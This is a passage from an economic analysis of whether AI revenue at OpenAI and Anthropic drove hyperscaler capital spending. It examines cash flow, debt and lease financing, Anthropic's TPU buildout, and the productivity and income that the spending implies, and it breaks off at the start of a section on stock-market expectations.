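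Many advertisers would otherwise have bought ordinary campaigns, so that $20 billion is not extra revenue from AI. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* reports Meta's finding that advertisers using its automated tools earned 22% more per dollar spent on ads. But those advertisers chose to use the tools, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Meta is not a clear example of a company that invested without AI income. Its revenue was $59.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (Goldman 2026), or about $240 billion a year. If AI accounted for even 5% of that, it would bring in $12 billion a year, almost as much as Microsoft's whole AI business at the end of 2024.

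Advertising is a less convincing explanation for Meta's spending on new models. Zuckerberg told investors that the business opportunity from Meta's AI assistant would come mostly after 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast capex of up to $135 billion, nearly double its 2025 spending, as it tried to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly describes cloud companies' capex as partly defensive, because a company that holds back may lose customers and partners.

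Apple did not join the build-out. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that capital spending rose relative to revenue at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but found no comparable rise at Apple. Apple was also highly profitable, so high profits alone were not enough to make a technology company build AI data centres. However, Apple is an imperfect comparison because it had no large cloud business to expand.

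Comparing firms can show whether each company responded to its own AI revenue, but not whether all of them responded to the industry's revenue. All five hyperscalers could see OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales growing, and that growth could have persuaded them to build at the same time. The evidence against a strong link between revenue and capital spending is therefore better for a company's own sales than for AI revenue as a whole.

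### Why lead-and-lag tests settle little

A standard statistical approach asks whether past changes in one series help to predict another. Economists call this a test of Granger causality. To test whether AI revenue leads capex, one would estimate:

capex growth(*t*) = *a* + Σ *bᵢ* × capex growth(*t* − *i*) + Σ *cᵢ* × revenue growth(*t* − *i*) + error

Here *t* is the quarter and *i* is the number of quarters of delay. If the *c* values are all zero, past revenue does not improve a forecast of capex based on past capex. Swapping the two series tests whether past capex improves a forecast of revenue based on past revenue.

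The 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025 give 11 quarterly growth rates. Testing for delays of up to a year between revenue and spending uses the first four as starting values. That leaves seven observations to estimate nine unknowns, so the equation has no unique solution. Testing for a delay of only one quarter leaves ten observations and three unknowns, but companies often order equipment and buildings much further ahead. The revenue data are even sparser, with a gap of more than a year in the reports for Anthropic.

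*The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) ran into this problem with a longer series. It compared data-centre electricity use in Ireland with the country's GDP over about 20 quarters. It cut the longest delay from eight quarters to four because there were too few observations, and it tested both directions because the correlations did not show clearly which series led. It also adjusted for picking the best of four delays, since one of several tests can look significant by chance.

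Shared growth makes it hard to tell whether capex or revenue moved first, even with more observations. If each grows at a steady rate, their logarithms are straight lines, which correlate perfectly however far one series is shifted in time. Only departures from steady growth provide information about timing, and some of these come from late deliveries, which can move a payment to another quarter without any change in plans.

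Common causes, such as a better AI model that raises both sales and expectations, are even harder to control for. If cloud companies respond to the model by ordering data centres and paying for them over the following year, revenue will appear to lead capital spending even if managers ignored the model's sales.

Foresight can produce the opposite error. A company that correctly expects demand will build before its revenue rises, just as people pick up umbrellas before it rains without causing the rain. A lead-and-lag test would show that capex leads revenue, but it might not reveal that the company built because it expected that revenue.

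No published regression appears to relate AI revenue to capex at the companies building AI infrastructure. Yu and colleagues come closest, with data on 510 companies in the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's use of AI from 1 to 5, based on passages in its annual report, and compared the scores with capex and other financial measures. They found no significant association between AI adoption and capex, and say their results are descriptive rather than causal.

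We can learn little about hyperscalers from this result. Most companies in the sample buy AI through the cloud, so they can adopt it without building data centres. Yu and colleagues note that the surge in technology capital spending involved fewer than half a dozen companies over two years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have had the top score every year since 2023, so the score cannot explain the differences between them or the growth in their spending. A useful study would need each company's AI revenue and an event that changed that revenue without changing expectations about AI.

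### The test from 2026

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, from $30 billion to $105 billion. If capex responded quickly and strongly to revenue, guidance for 2026 should have risen sharply during the year. Fitzgerald records these forecasts, in billions of dollars:

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
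| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total rose about 14% from January to October. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate rather than company guidance, so part of the increase may only reflect better information. For the other three companies, the midpoint of guidance rose 11%, from $505 billion to $560 billion.

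Comparing that 11% with the full rise in lab revenue gives an elasticity of only 0.08. This is too harsh a test, because managers must have expected some growth when they set their January budgets. If they had expected the labs to keep growing as fast as in 2025, they would have forecast about $75 billion of annualised revenue for August. The response to the unexpected part is then:

ln(560/505) ÷ ln(105/75) = 0.10 ÷ 0.34 = 0.31

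This is close to the observed elasticity of 0.35 for 2023 to 2025, but the match depends on an assumption about what managers expected. A lower forecast would make the revenue surprise larger and the elasticity smaller.

Much of the increase in expected spending also came before the 2026 revenue surge. Analysts' consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). But the companies' January guidance had already far exceeded analysts' estimates, and by 9 February Chalfin and Pugh expected the five hyperscalers to spend about $750 billion. Adding the earlier forecast for Oracle to October's guidance gives around $795 billion, only 6% more than the February figure.

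The companies had probably settled most of their 2026 spending by the time lab revenue began rising sharply. January's guidance may still have reflected revenue growth in 2025, so its timing is evidence against a fast response to sales but not against a delayed one.

If spending responds to lab revenue with a delay, the response to the 2026 revenue surge should appear in 2027. In October, Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion, 37% more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance. Spending would then grow at about half its 2026 rate, after much faster growth in lab revenue. Shortages of sites, power or cash could hold spending back, so slower growth would not prove that revenue had little effect. Amazon justified its spending with a forecast that AWS could grow by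 more than 40% in each of 2027 and 2028.

Higher component prices, which Meta gave as one reason for raising its guidance, are an alternative explanation for the revisions during 2026. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. If that share applied to total capex at all three companies, a 17% rise in equipment prices would raise spending by 11% even if they bought no additional servers.

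The pattern across companies also fits a shared rise in costs. From January to October, the midpoint of capex guidance rose 10% at Amazon, 11% at Alphabet and 12% at Meta, even though the three earn money from AI in very different ways. A shared improvement in the outlook for AI could have had the same effect. Prices and demand are also hard to separate, because the data-centre boom is probably one reason components became more expensive. The revisions are therefore a rough upper limit on how much capex responded to revenue within the year. If higher prices explain a large part of these increases, the response in computing equipment was much smaller.

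## Where the money came from: existing profits, debt and investors in labs

Payments from AI customers could have funded only a small part of the data centres that the hyperscalers built in 2025. The five hyperscalers' cash capex that year was about $413 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic had computing bills of about $24.6 billion. If their suppliers had spent all of that money on new buildings and equipment, and none on electricity or staff, it would have covered 6% of the capex. The roughly $60 billion that all customers paid for generative AI would have covered less than 15%.

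These figures exclude the advertising income that AI helped Google and Meta earn, which neither company discloses. Most of the companies' other income came from advertising, retail, software and ordinary cloud services, which were already large businesses before ChatGPT. Their spending could therefore have followed their total income rather than their AI income.

### Cash from older businesses

Meta is the simplest case. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $50.1 billion of the company's $51.2 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. After paying for its data centres, Meta still had $10.6 billion of free cash flow (operating cash flow minus cash capex).

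In 2025, Amazon reported operating profit of $45.6 billion at its cloud division, AWS, and $34.3 billion in the segments that contain its shops and most of its advertising. AWS's profit was $5.8 billion higher than in 2024, but Amazon's spending on property and equipment rose by $50.7 billion. If all the extra profit at AWS had come from AI, that profit would have covered 11% of the extra spending. Profit understates the cash AWS generated, because it is calculated after depreciation. But Amazon's total operating cash flow rose by only $23.6 billion, less than half the increase in spending.

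Amazon reports its cash flow over 12 months, which removes the effect of the Christmas season. The figures below come from its results for the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars. Capex here is the difference between the two cash flow figures:

| 12 months to September | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 50.3 | 21.4 |
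| 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

In the year to September 2024, Amazon's operating cash flow rose by $41.0 billion and its capex by $14.7 billion, so it had more cash left over than the year before even as it started its AI build-out. In the following year, cash flow rose by $18.0 billion and capex by $50.9 billion. Amazon's early spending is consistent with reinvesting income from the whole company, but its later spending grew far too quickly for growth in that income to cover it.

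### When capex overtook cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with cash capex at all five hyperscalers, using their filings with the US securities regulator. For each series, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly totals from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the first quarter of 2026:

ln(quarterly amount) = *a* + *g* × time + error

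Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so the ratio of capex to cash flow rose by about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). Epoch AI projected that capex would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Working backwards from that date at the same growth rates gives capex of about 35% of operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2023 and 78% in the last quarter of 2025.

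If the hyperscalers had kept investing 35% of their cash flow, their capex would have grown by 23% a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth in cash flow accounts for about 39% of the growth in capex. The other 61% came from spending a larger share of that cash on data centres and other long-lived assets.

Third-quarter results for 2026 allow a check on the projection. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives free cash flow for four of the companies, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives Oracle's for June to August:

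| | Epoch AI's projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |
| Oracle | Already crossed | −5.4 |
| All five | Third quarter of 2026 | −31.5 |

Free cash flow was negative at every company except Microsoft, and the combined total was negative in the quarter Epoch AI had projected, with a deficit of $31.5 billion. The companies define free cash flow slightly differently, but the differences are small relative to that deficit. The projections for individual companies were less accurate. Meta's free cash flow turned negative a year earlier than projected, and Alphabet's, which was already negative in the second quarter, turned negative three quarters earlier.

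Some of the deficit was due to timing. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier even though its operating profit rose 30% (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Working capital, such as unsold stock and unpaid customer bills, absorbed $17.4 billion in cash. Alphabet had begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and its inventory had grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Without the working-capital outflow, its free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement in the same quarter. If it paid 25% of that by the end of September, the payment would account for its entire shortfall.

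Amazon's spending was also uneven. 董 calculates in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场* that Amazon's forecast for 2026 leaves only about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, after $75.9 billion in the third. If that spending were spread evenly across the two quarters and Alphabet's working-capital outflow were removed, the five companies' combined free cash flow would be about zero. But Amazon may well exceed its forecast, and late deliveries from suppliers made Microsoft's free cash flow look better than it otherwise would have.

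The New York Fed's blog dates the change to late 2025, two or three quarters earlier than Epoch AI's trend. Including leases would also give an earlier date than counting only cash spending. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that free cash flow had fallen below capex. That threshold is much easier to reach, because free cash flow already has capex subtracted from it and so falls below capex once capex passes half of operating cash flow. On Epoch AI's trend, that happened around mid-2024.

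A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. All five hyperscalers were profitable. According to 王, the rating agency S&P Global expects free cash flow across the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

### What a link between cash flow and investment means

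Companies with more cash tend to invest more, and economists disagree about why. If a company could always borrow at a fair price, its cash would not affect its investment, because it would build every project worth building and borrow whatever it lacked.

Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen took up the question in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988), using 422 US manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They estimated an equation of this form:

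*I*/*K* = *a* + *b* × *Q* + *c* × (*CF*/*K*) + error

Here *I* is investment, *K* is the capital stock and *CF* is cash flow. *Q* compares the company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and stands in for how good its investment opportunities are. The coefficient *c* gives the extra dollars invested for each extra dollar of cash flow. It was about 0.46 among companies that paid very little in dividends and 0.23 among those that paid the most. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen read the higher number as a sign that financing limits led these companies to keep their profits, because outside money cost them more.

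Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales disputed this in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997). They read annual reports and managers' statements from the same 49 low-dividend companies. In most years, most of the companies could have invested more. The companies with the fewest signs of financing trouble had the strongest link between cash flow and investment, the opposite of what the 1988 interpretation requires.

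Kaplan and Zingales had a theoretical objection as well. Suppose a company has *W* of its own cash, invests *I* and raises the difference from outside, at an extra cost *C*. It invests until the return on the last dollar, *F*′(*I*), equals 1 + *C*′(*I* − *W*). An extra dollar of its own cash then raises investment by:

d*I*/d*W* = *C*″ / (*C*″ − *F*″)

The response depends on how steeply the extra cost of outside money rises as the company raises more (*C*″) and how quickly returns fall as it invests more (*F*″, which is negative). It does not depend directly on how high that extra cost is. If a company paid a huge but constant premium on every borrowed dollar, *C*″ would be 0 and the company would show no response, even though financing costs severely limited its investment.

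If hyperscalers lacked access to outside money, a dollar from advertising would have raised capex by as much as a dollar from AI. AI revenue would have mattered only as part of total cash, and so only slightly. If Kaplan and Zingales' side of the argument is right, investment can rise with cash flow because managers are cautious about borrowing, or because good results are a sign of better opportunities that *Q* does not measure. AI sales could then have affected capex by more than their cash value, since managers learn more about demand for AI from those sales than from the profits of an online shop.

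The hyperscalers do not seem to have been short of money from 2023 to 2025. Aldasoro and colleagues show that they had long carried much less debt than other US firms. Alphabet was still buying back its own shares in the third quarter of 2025, and a company short of money for data centres could have stopped its buybacks first. Alphabet had stopped them by the third quarter of 2026.

Amazon's capex also had no stable relationship to its cash flow. In the year to September 2024, capex rose by 36 cents for each extra dollar of operating cash flow, within the range that Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen found. In the next two years, it rose by $2.83 and $2.52 for each extra dollar. These ratios do not control for investment opportunities as their 1988 equation does, but a company that spends an extra $2.83 for each extra dollar of cash flow has to fund the rest by using savings, borrowing or selling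 shares.

### The turn to debt

Bonds were the hyperscalers' main source of outside money. The companies issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). That equals about a quarter of their cash capex that year, but the bonds may have funded less than that, because companies also issue bonds to repay old ones. The cost of insuring the companies' debt against default rose at the same time, most for those with lower credit ratings.

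Borrowing was a minor source of funds for most of 2023 to 2025. FactSet, which measures the increase in debt rather than total bond sales, put that increase at 9% of capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026, when capex was around $490 billion. The annual increase in debt therefore grew from roughly $20 billion to more than $150 billion.

Amazon's borrowing grew especially quickly. 董 reports that the company's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and that its quarterly interest bill more than tripled to $1.7 billion. That was only 6% of its operating profit, so interest costs alone were unlikely to stop it borrowing more.

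Alphabet sold shares as well as bonds. FactSet describes Alphabet's $84.75 billion offering in June 2026 as the largest ever by a listed company, although $40 billion of it was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards. According to Rijo, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, together more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter. It was raising money in advance, since it planned to spend even more in the fourth quarter.

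Oracle has less room to borrow. It had $125 billion of debt in August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), and S&P had cut its rating in July to one step above speculative grade. Its quarterly capex still rose from $8.5 billion to $28.5 billion in a year. According to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's summary of the results call, Oracle expected capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for its financial year but a net cash cost of no more than $70 billion, because some customers pay in advance or bring their own equipment.

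Such advance payments can also make operating cash flow overstate the income a company has already earned. Oracle's operating cash flow was about $23 billion in that quarter, nearly five times its net profit of $4.7 billion. Depreciation explains some of the gap, but prepayments for computing that Oracle had not yet delivered probably explain a good part of it.

Leases bring in outside money less visibly. In a common arrangement, a separate company borrows to build a data centre, and the hyperscaler owns a minority stake and signs a long lease. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler takes on regular payments, much like those on a loan, while most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. FactSet estimates the five companies' commitments under leases that had not yet begun at about $820 billion. Microsoft relies on finance leases more than the others, which helps explain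 why its free cash flow remained positive.

Someone who buys an Amazon bond has a claim on the whole company, including its shops and advertising, and can expect repayment even if AI disappoints. Someone who lends to a company that owns a single data centre depends much more on AI customers for repayment. Rising debt at a hyperscaler shows that its spending has outgrown its current income, but it is weak evidence that bond buyers share the company's expectations for AI.

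Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers, is often closer to the second type. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that such funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, almost 8% of all their loans, up from less than 1%. This broad category includes any firm that the data provider PitchBook classes under AI, big data or cloud technology. AI-related borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. Lenders apparently saw AI firms as ordinary credit risks, while share prices implied exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. The two views may be compatible, though, because lenders gain nothing from exceptional profits and care mainly about the chance of default.

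### The labs' customers, bills and investors

OpenAI and Anthropic had no older businesses to draw on. Both spent more on computing than they earned in 2024 and 2025 (in billions of dollars):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| OpenAI's computing costs | Not known | About 6 | 16–17 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic's computing costs | 0.43 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

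The 2024 figure for OpenAI, about $6 billion, is an inference from Anthropic's $2.4 billion cloud bill and Epoch AI's report that Anthropic's bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. For 2025, the lower figure is the press estimate that Epoch AI cites and the higher one is Microsoft's bill, which probably includes some shared revenue. OpenAI's rented data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

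Investors covered the gap between the labs' spending and their revenue. Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI announced funding rounds of $6.6 billion in October 2024 and up to $40 billion in March 2025. Amazon promised Anthropic a total of $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic announced rounds of $3.5 billion and $13 billion in 2025. Each lab's announced funding for 2025 was more than three times its revenue that year. Announced amounts can exceed the cash a lab has received, because investors often pay in stages.

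The labs' computing costs tracked revenue more closely than hyperscaler capex did. From 2024 to 2025, the observed elasticity of computing costs with respect to a lab's own revenue was about 0.8 at OpenAI and 0.44 at Anthropic. The elasticity of total hyperscaler capex with respect to the two labs' combined revenue was 0.34. Part of the link between computing costs and revenue is automatic, because serving more customers requires more computing. The OpenAI estimate depends on an inferred figure for 2024.

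Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen's account fits the labs better than it fits Amazon or Alphabet. A lab with little cash of its own can spend only what customers and investors provide, and fast sales growth helps it raise money from investors. An extra dollar of revenue can therefore lead to more than a dollar of spending on computing. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and Epoch AI cites reports that its computing bill would then rise from about $3 billion to $6 billion in one quarter. This is one of the clearest cases of spending rising soon after revenue, although Anthropic must have arranged much of that capacity earlier.

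### Anthropic's $50 billion buildout

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project, none of which Anthropic had to borrow itself. Of this debt, $34.5 billion was for Google's TPU systems and $15.2 billion was for the data centres to house them.

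To finance the chips, investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo lend to a company set up solely to buy the TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it.

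The debt has three layers. The first two are senior, which means that their lenders are ahead of the third in the queue for repayment:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, a chip company that benefits when more TPU systems go into use, guarantees the senior debt up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the used systems sold for $15 billion. The senior lenders would receive the $15 billion from the sale and another $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would get nothing.

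The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do, which saves up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid first.

A rough calculation shows how much future revenue the lease required. Suppose that all the debt is drawn at once, that equal yearly payments repay it in full over five years, and that Treasury yields are 4%. The average interest rate *r* is then about 6%, and the yearly payment is:

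34.5 × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−5) = $8.2 billion

That is almost all the annualised revenue Anthropic had when it announced the project, and it doesn't cover buildings, electricity or staff. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same payment would have been about 17% of it. The actual payments start smaller because the systems arrive in stages.

The data centres rely on a longer chain of payments. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build, then leases the finished building to Fluidstack, a cloud company. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Fluidstack pays the rent that repays the lenders. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to complete the buildings, and Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease. Google received rights to TeraWulf shares in return for its guarantee.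 The lenders still charge 7.75% interest there, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's guarantee.

This is investment based on expected income, because the lenders committed money for equipment and buildings that had yet to earn anything. But all of the financing except the $4.5 billion B layer, about 9% of the total, has a supplier's guarantee behind it, so for that part lenders could rely on Broadcom's or Google's finances as well as Anthropic's prospects. Both suppliers gain from selling or installing more TPUs.

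Epoch AI places much of the financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, and treats it as a test of whether investors will lend against future growth. But that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter alone, so a lender who signed in March had much stronger evidence of demand than one who signed in January. Some of this debt may therefore have followed revenue growth.

Very little of this spending appears in the usual capex totals, because the leasing company owns the equipment and the project companies own the buildings. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone plan to extend the chip-leasing arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs by 2028. At that scale, guarantees from a few suppliers would offer less protection, because a fall in demand for AI could cause several labs to miss payments at once, just as the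 chips' resale value was falling.

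## What the spending implied about expected revenue

Revenue from AI customers covered only a small part of the cost of the data centres built by the end of 2025, so the companies building them must have expected more income later or had some other reason to build. Goswami (2026) argues in *The AI Investment Cycle* that investing far ahead of AI revenue is neither unusual nor necessarily irrational. Whether it was reasonable depends on how much income the companies needed to expect. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, the five hyperscalers' spending through 2025 required about $110 billion a year of extra income, and their forecast spending through 2027 raises that to more than $600 billion.

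### Working backwards from capex

The investment rule in Wachter and Wachter's model can also be used to infer from capex what managers must have expected. They assume that investors require a 15% return and that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. To cover both, the last dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year after running costs.

The return on that last dollar depends on the ratio of productivity to capital. If a company's productivity doubles, it earns more than 40 cents on the last dollar until it has doubled its capital too. Desired capital therefore rises in proportion to productivity. The 40-cent cost is the same before and after productivity rises, so it cancels out. The growth in capital is then enough to calculate the growth in productivity.

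The calculation starts from the $155 billion that the five firms spent in 2022. If that spending only replaced worn-out capital, and a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the firms owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Now suppose that productivity multiplies by *J* just before 2024. Over the next four years, the firms have to replace the first year's wear, expand their capital to the new level, and then replace the wear on this larger stock for three years:

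*I* = δ*K*₀ + (*J* − 1)*K*₀ + 3δ*JK*₀

Here *I* is total capex from 2024 to 2027, *K*₀ is the starting capital and δ is the yearly depreciation rate. Solving for *J* gives:

*J* = (*I*/*K*₀ + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + 3δ) = (2,452/620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69

Productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold for the last dollar of investment to break even. The capital spending total of $2,452 billion includes forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027.

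In the model, the jump has already happened by 2024 and managers can see it. But managers who thought a jump was only possible could have spent just as much. Under the model's condition, with a capital share of one third, a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold jump justifies the same capital as a certain 2.7-fold jump, and so does a 20% chance of a 13.5-fold jump. Capex alone therefore can't show whether managers were confident of a large gain or betting on a small chance of a much larger one.

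### Testing the assumptions

The 2.7-fold figure changes considerably under other reasonable assumptions. The 15% depreciation case comes from Wachter and Wachter, and the other alternatives are new calculations with their equations:

| Assumption | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's main case | 2.7-fold |
| Capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2-fold |
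| Required return falls from 15% to 10% | 2.2-fold |
| Capex in 2027 is no higher than in 2026 | 2.4-fold |
| Spending follows its actual and forecast timing | 3.5-fold |
| Half the 2022 baseline is ordinary spending that never grows | 4.4-fold |

The model has the firms spend about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and $417 billion in each later year, but actual spending started at $226 billion and kept rising. Equipment bought later has had less time to wear out, so the firms end 2027 with more capital than the model assumes. Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4-fold to 5.0-fold for later spending.

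The baseline has an even larger effect. Part of the $155 billion went to warehouses and offices, so the firms started with less than $620 billion of AI capital, and the new spending implies faster growth from that smaller base. The 4.4-fold figure is probably too high, though, because Amazon's ordinary spending has grown.

No company had published a capex forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter based their estimate on leases, contracts and recent spending. For Oracle, they used the company's sales forecast and assumed that capex would stay at about the same share of sales. That part of the estimate assumes a link between spending and revenue, so it can't be evidence for one. But Oracle accounts for only $105 billion of the 2027 total, and analysts later forecast about $1.1 trillion of hyperscaler capex for 2027, which is close to the full estimate.

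It is harder to test whether the firms invested sensibly. If managers expected a profit above the required return, they must have believed in a jump larger than 2.7-fold, so the calculation understates their expectations. If they were too optimistic, the calculation can overstate what AI will deliver.

### How much income the spending required

A required rise in productivity is hard to compare with AI sales, but the model also implies a dollar amount. If each dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year, the extra capital determines the extra income. The figures below start from $620 billion of capital at the end of 2023, add each year's capex and subtract 25% depreciation:

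| End of year | Capital ($ billion) | Growth since 2023 | Extra yearly income required ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 899 | 1.5-fold | 112 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1,429 | 2.3-fold | 324 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 2,162 | 3.5-fold | 617 |

Customers were paying for generative AI at a rate of about $120 billion a year in early 2026, so revenue had already reached the $112 billion required by the end of 2025. But that $112 billion has to remain after electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take half of revenue, customers would have to pay $224 billion. Even $112 billion was a bold expectation when the firms were setting their 2025 budgets, because OpenAI and Anthropic then had annualised revenue of only about $6.5 billion.

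The amount for 2027, $617 billion, is about 3.5 times what customers were paying in June 2026. If revenue kept growing by 35% a quarter, it would reach that amount in just over a year. If half of revenue went to running costs, the remaining half would take a little over two quarters longer to reach it.

Some of this income could come from sources other than AI sales, such as better-targeted advertisements at Meta or lower costs at Amazon's warehouses. Some of the extra capital is also unrelated to AI. The table is therefore a better guide to the scale of the firms' expectations than to any firm's forecast of AI revenue.

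### What share prices add

Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its capital, is another measure of expectations. If a new data centre costs $10 billion and raises a company's market value by $12 billion, the q for that investment is 1.2 and the company should build it. A high q can justify investment long before any revenue arrives, because share prices reflect the profits that investors expect.

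Econbrowser's *q-theory in a Time of AI* puts q for all US non-financial companies at close to 2 in the second quarter of 2025, compared with about 1.5 at the peak of the dot-com boom. Part of the increase may come from software, research and other intangible assets, which add to a company's value but not to the measured cost of its physical capital. After a rough adjustment for these assets, q was 1.35 in 2025, lower than the 1.54 of early 2000. Econbrowser warns against relying on this adjustment because it is much like removing a straight-line trend from a series that may not have one.

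These figures also measure average q, while investment depends on marginal q, the value that one more project adds per dollar spent. If investors value a company at $300 billion and its capital would cost $100 billion to replace, its average q is 3. But if most of that value comes from a popular search engine, another $10 billion data centre might add only $9 billion in value, giving a marginal q of 0.9. The two measures are equal only under strict conditions, including perfect competition and capital that is all of one kind, and the hyperscalers meet neither of these.

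Without AI spending, corporate equipment investment would have been negative in late 2025, according to an estimate that Wachter and Wachter cite. A high q for the whole corporate sector evidently did not lead to a general investment boom, so it alone can't explain why a few technology companies spent so much.

Share prices can also raise investment when investors are wrong. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, builds a model in which capital grows faster when q is higher:

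growth rate of capital = ψ × ln(*q*) − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations, and δ is again depreciation. If ψ were 0.5, a 20% rise in q would raise capital's annual growth rate by about 9 percentage points.

In Caballero's model, investors believe that capital earns more than it really does. This belief raises q and investment at once, although it adds nothing to what the capital produces. Investors then learn from actual returns, and the mistaken part of the expected return shrinks over time:

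*x*ₜ = *x*₀ ÷ (1 + *h*₀*t*)

Here *x*₀ is the initial error, *t* is time in years and *h*₀ is the weight that investors first give to new evidence. If investors initially overestimate the return by 4 percentage points and *h*₀ is 0.5, the error falls to 2 points after two years and 1 point after six. If the economy has built enough capital by then, it can keep it even after share prices fall.

This suggests that AI revenue could affect investment even when it pays for little of the spending, because strong sales would support investors' optimism and keep valuations high. The effect should be largest early on, because investors in the model give less weight to each new piece of evidence as they learn more. Caballero uses the model to illustrate a mechanism and does not fit it to data, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

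### Companies whose shares rose with AI use

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) links stock-market expectations about AI to later capex across many companies. The paper mainly examines hiring, but it also tests whether companies with more exposure to AI went on to invest more.

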